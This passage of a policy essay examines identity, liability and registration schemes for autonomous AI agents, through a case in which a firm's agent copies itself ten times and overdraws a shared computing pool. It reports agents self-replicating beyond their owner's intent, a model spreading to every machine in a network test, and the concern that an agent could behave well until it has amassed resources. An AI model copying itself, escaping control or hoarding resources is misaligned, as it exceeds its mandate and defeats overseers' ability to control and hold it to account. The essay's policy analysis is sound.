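Arbel and colleagues call the link from an action to a human principal "thin" identity. "Thick" identity means sorting agents into lasting units, each with its own coherent goals. Thin identity is enough to send A the hospital's bill, because A owns all eleven agents however anyone counts them. It fails when a copy escapes its owner and runs on a stranger's computer, because there may be nobody to answer for it. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a 2026 test by Anthropic in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines in a network in four of five trials, although the researchers had made the machines trivial to break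 into.

### What it costs to keep out false identities

An owner can also register agents that only look independent, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. A registration fee is one remedy, but it can be surprisingly expensive for honest members.

Suppose the pool divides its 600 hours equally among registered agents, and an hour is worth $10. With thirty agents, A's five receive 100 hours. If A registers a sixth, it receives 6/31 of the pool, or about 116 hours, and gains about $161 a month. A monthly fee per agent has to be at least that high to deter A. Thirty honest registrations would then cost about $4,840 a month, while the whole pool is worth $6,000.

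A refundable bond is easier on honest members because they get it back. If the pool has a 10% chance each month of discovering that an extra agent is a disguised duplicate, the risk of losing a bond of about $1,610 would cancel out the expected gain. The thirty agents' owners would have to lock up about $48,000 between them.

Counting by verified owner removes the gain, because a sixth agent gives A no extra hours. But A could set up a second company and join again as a seventh firm, so the check has to identify the people who own each company.

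| Remedy | Cost in privacy | Cost in openness |
|---|---|---|
| Registration fee | Small, since the payer can stay anonymous | Keeps out small users, while a rich attacker can pay |
| Refundable bond | Moderate, since finding duplicates takes data on who controls what | Keeps out owners without spare cash |
| Verified owner | High, since someone holds a list of who runs which agent | Keeps out people who can't prove who they are or have good reason to hide it |

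A graded scheme would restrict openness less. Under Kevin Werbach's proposal, as *Law at the Speed of AI* describes it, every agent would have a basic identifier, deployers who register more details would be offered legal protections, and only the highest level would require a bond.

Privacy depends largely on who can connect an agent to a name. Arbel and colleagues compare their proposed check to a card payment, in which the shop sees a valid card and the bank withholds the customer's name unless the law requires disclosure. But they also want changes of ownership recorded publicly, which could let anyone look up who is behind an agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* would leave names out of the public register, which protects owners better but gives more power to whoever holds the full records.

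Reputation is not yet a good substitute for these checks. Reid and colleagues found no deployed system that both resists false identities and avoids giving too much weight to praise.

### The law in force

No legal system yet treats an AI agent as a person, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*, so A's agent can't owe the hospital anything. The closest existing model is the law of agency, which covers people who act for others. An agent's act binds the principal if the principal authorized it, expressly or by implication. It also binds the principal if the principal led others to believe the agent had authority and they reasonably relied on that. Even if A told its agent never to make copies, A would probably owe the pool for those hours if it had also told the pool to treat any request signed with A's key as A's own.

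Agency law is less helpful with harm to outsiders. A principal's liability for the harm an agent causes depends partly on how much control the principal has, so an owner might escape liability by exercising less control. Noam Kolt identifies this problem in *Governing AI Agents* and would instead divide liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. In the hospital's case, A could have forbidden copying and the pool could have counted hours by firm, so both might be partly liable.

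Courts have so far looked for a company to hold responsible for what software does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The same year, a federal court in California let a claim proceed that Workday, which sells AI software for screening job applicants, had acted as an employer's agent. But in a November 2026 filing for its share offering, Anthropic told investors it was unclear whether an agent's actions could create binding obligations for its user.

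The European Union's AI Act requires providers of certain high-risk systems to register themselves and their systems in a public database. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, so this duty may not yet bind a particular provider even though it is law. The database doesn't record what an agent does or on whose authority it acts, and most agents probably fall outside it. Estonia is separately testing ID codes for AI agents.

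The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers of defective software strictly liable, so a victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates individuals, so a patient injured by defective software might use it, but the hospital couldn't use it to recover its $40,000.

The United States relies mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI, including agents, to break into computers. The order also specifies that its section on new models does not authorise compulsory licensing. It probably wouldn't help the hospital, because the computer-intrusion law depends on which parts of a system someone was entitled to use, and A was entitled to use the pool.

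On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The case will test how far the state's general laws on public nuisance and unfair business practices apply to a developer whose agents do harm.

### Companies that agents run

Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a new kind of company owned by people and run by agents. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Any action signed with its key would count as its own, even one taken by a rogue helper.

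If A ran its agents through an A-corp, the hospital would sue the A-corp, and the court wouldn't have to decide whether the overdraw involved one agent or eleven. The A-corp would pay from its assets, leaving the agents in charge with less money for computing time, which they need for almost any goal. Arbel and colleagues expect these agents to avoid such losses by giving control only to agents that share their goals. A-corps that chose badly would waste their assets and fail, so those that survived would tend to act as single units that respond to penalties. Arbel and colleagues also expect the cost of registering and funding an A-corp to discourage owners from creating one for every copy.

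Arbel and colleagues doubt that enough owners would adopt the form voluntarily. Victims such as the hospital often never chose to deal with the agent, so they could not insist on a registered one. Agents may also present false credentials. Both sides of an illegal trade want secrecy, and an ordinary business may prefer not to check so that it can later say it didn't know. Arbel and colleagues would therefore eventually require agents to register before taking economically significant actions and require businesses to check. A business that failed to check might share the liability. A lighter version would cover only high-risk fields such as finance and health care.

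This is still a proposal. Laws in Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that govern themselves through software. Arbel and colleagues treat them as a precedent, but the laws don't require agents to act through a registered company.

By default, the owners of an A-corp would risk only what they had put into it, although courts could pursue them personally for fraud or for leaving it with too little money. This limit can make carelessness profitable. Suppose a job has a 20% chance of causing $40,000 of harm, and a $5,000 precaution would remove the risk. The expected harm is $8,000, so the precaution is worth taking. But an A-corp with only $10,000 would expect to lose just $2,000, so it would save money by skipping the precaution. It would need to have at least $25,000 at stake before the precaution made financial sense. A law on A-corps should therefore require a minimum level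 of assets or insurance that rises with the harm the agents could do.

### Checking authority before each act

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), that would try to block the overdraw before it happened. An independent registry first ties each agent to a legal person. The owner then writes a mandate that pairs ordinary legal language with code. Before each significant action, software attached to the agent checks the action against the mandate and can allow it, block it or refer it to a human. When the agent deals with another organisation, it presents a signed credential that the other side can verify. Afterwards, both sides submit records of the rules they applied, and the system checks them for mismatches.

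The mandate also specifies whether an agent may copy itself. Each copy needs its own registry entry under the original's and can't have more authority than the original. In the hospital's case, the software would either have blocked the ten copies or listed them all under A in the registry. Cancelling A's authority would then have cancelled theirs too.

The software can only apply the mandate it has. If A's mandate had capped each agent at 20 hours and allowed copies, the software would have approved all eleven requests. *Law at the Speed of AI* acknowledges that poor drafting can do more harm than good, that some copies will run outside the system, and that organisations could collude to submit matching false records. The benefits would grow with the share of agents registered. Simulations comparing AULA with existing controls were still running in November 2026, and no results had been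 published.

*Law at the Speed of AI* argues that AI companies shouldn't own the infrastructure that governs their agents, because nobody should judge their own case. A similar concern applies to Nooriam, the company that developed AULA's two shared protocols and maintains them for now, although an independent standards body could take over.

### Whether to punish the agent as well

Arbel and colleagues want penalties to reach agents' own assets because penalties on people have limits. An owner may be abroad, dead or unable to pay. Even a careful owner can't watch every decision, since people use agents largely to avoid having to. Arbel and colleagues compare penalizing only people to a legal system that could punish Walmart for a murder by an employee but could never punish the employee.

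*Law at the Speed of AI* keeps every obligation with a legal person, at least until the law changes. No one has shown that penalizing an agent after the fact changes what it does next. AULA can still restrict or cancel an agent's permissions, which works even if the agent learns nothing from it.

In the Cournot experiment, agents colluded less when fines reduced their profits, which gives some support to penalties on agents. But those agents were told to maximise long-run profit, so the fines counted directly against their goal. A fine next month might not deter an agent whose only task is to finish a job tonight. No experiment seems to have tested an A-corp.

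The two positions are closer than they look, because people own the A-corp and lose money when it pays for harm. The sharper disagreement is over whether agents should control property they can use for their own goals. Arbel and colleagues suggest that an A-corp might pay its helper agents by giving them control of such property. One objection is that an agent could behave well until it had gathered enough resources to cause serious harm. Arbel and colleagues reply that agents would otherwise gather resources in secret, whereas courts could see and confiscate an A-corp's assets. This reply assumes that courts would notice in time. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning companies run by algorithms because they would mostly be useful for crime.

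For the pool, the safer course is to fine firms and restrict agents. Firm A would pay compensation and lose some of next month's hours, and its agents would lose the right to register copies. This would put pressure on the firm and prevent a repeat without giving the agents any property.

### Five recommendations for agents with several owners

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, announced in September 2026, draws on a workshop in Paris with the Brookings Institution. It addresses systems whose agents have different developers and operators, and makes non-binding recommendations for action in five areas.

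The first is identification, through standard agent IDs and registries of models, which could have shown at once that the ten copies belonged to A. The second is testing how agents behave together in closed environments, where the firms might have found the gap in the quota rule. The memo also calls for continuous monitoring with automatic containment, which would have helped here because the overdraw happened at night, when people may not have been watching. The fourth is reporting incidents before they grow into wider failures. The last is incentives, including liability rules, insurance and procurement standards. A hospital could, for example, refuse to buy from any firm whose computing pool was uninsured.

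The six firms would need a government or a standards body to back a registry that strangers trust, but they could test their agents together, contain runaway jobs and share reports of near misses under their own agreement.

They could also set up a common fund, or buy insurance, that pays an injured outsider before the firms settle who was to blame. If they never agreed, six equal payments of about $6,667 would still cover the hospital's bill.
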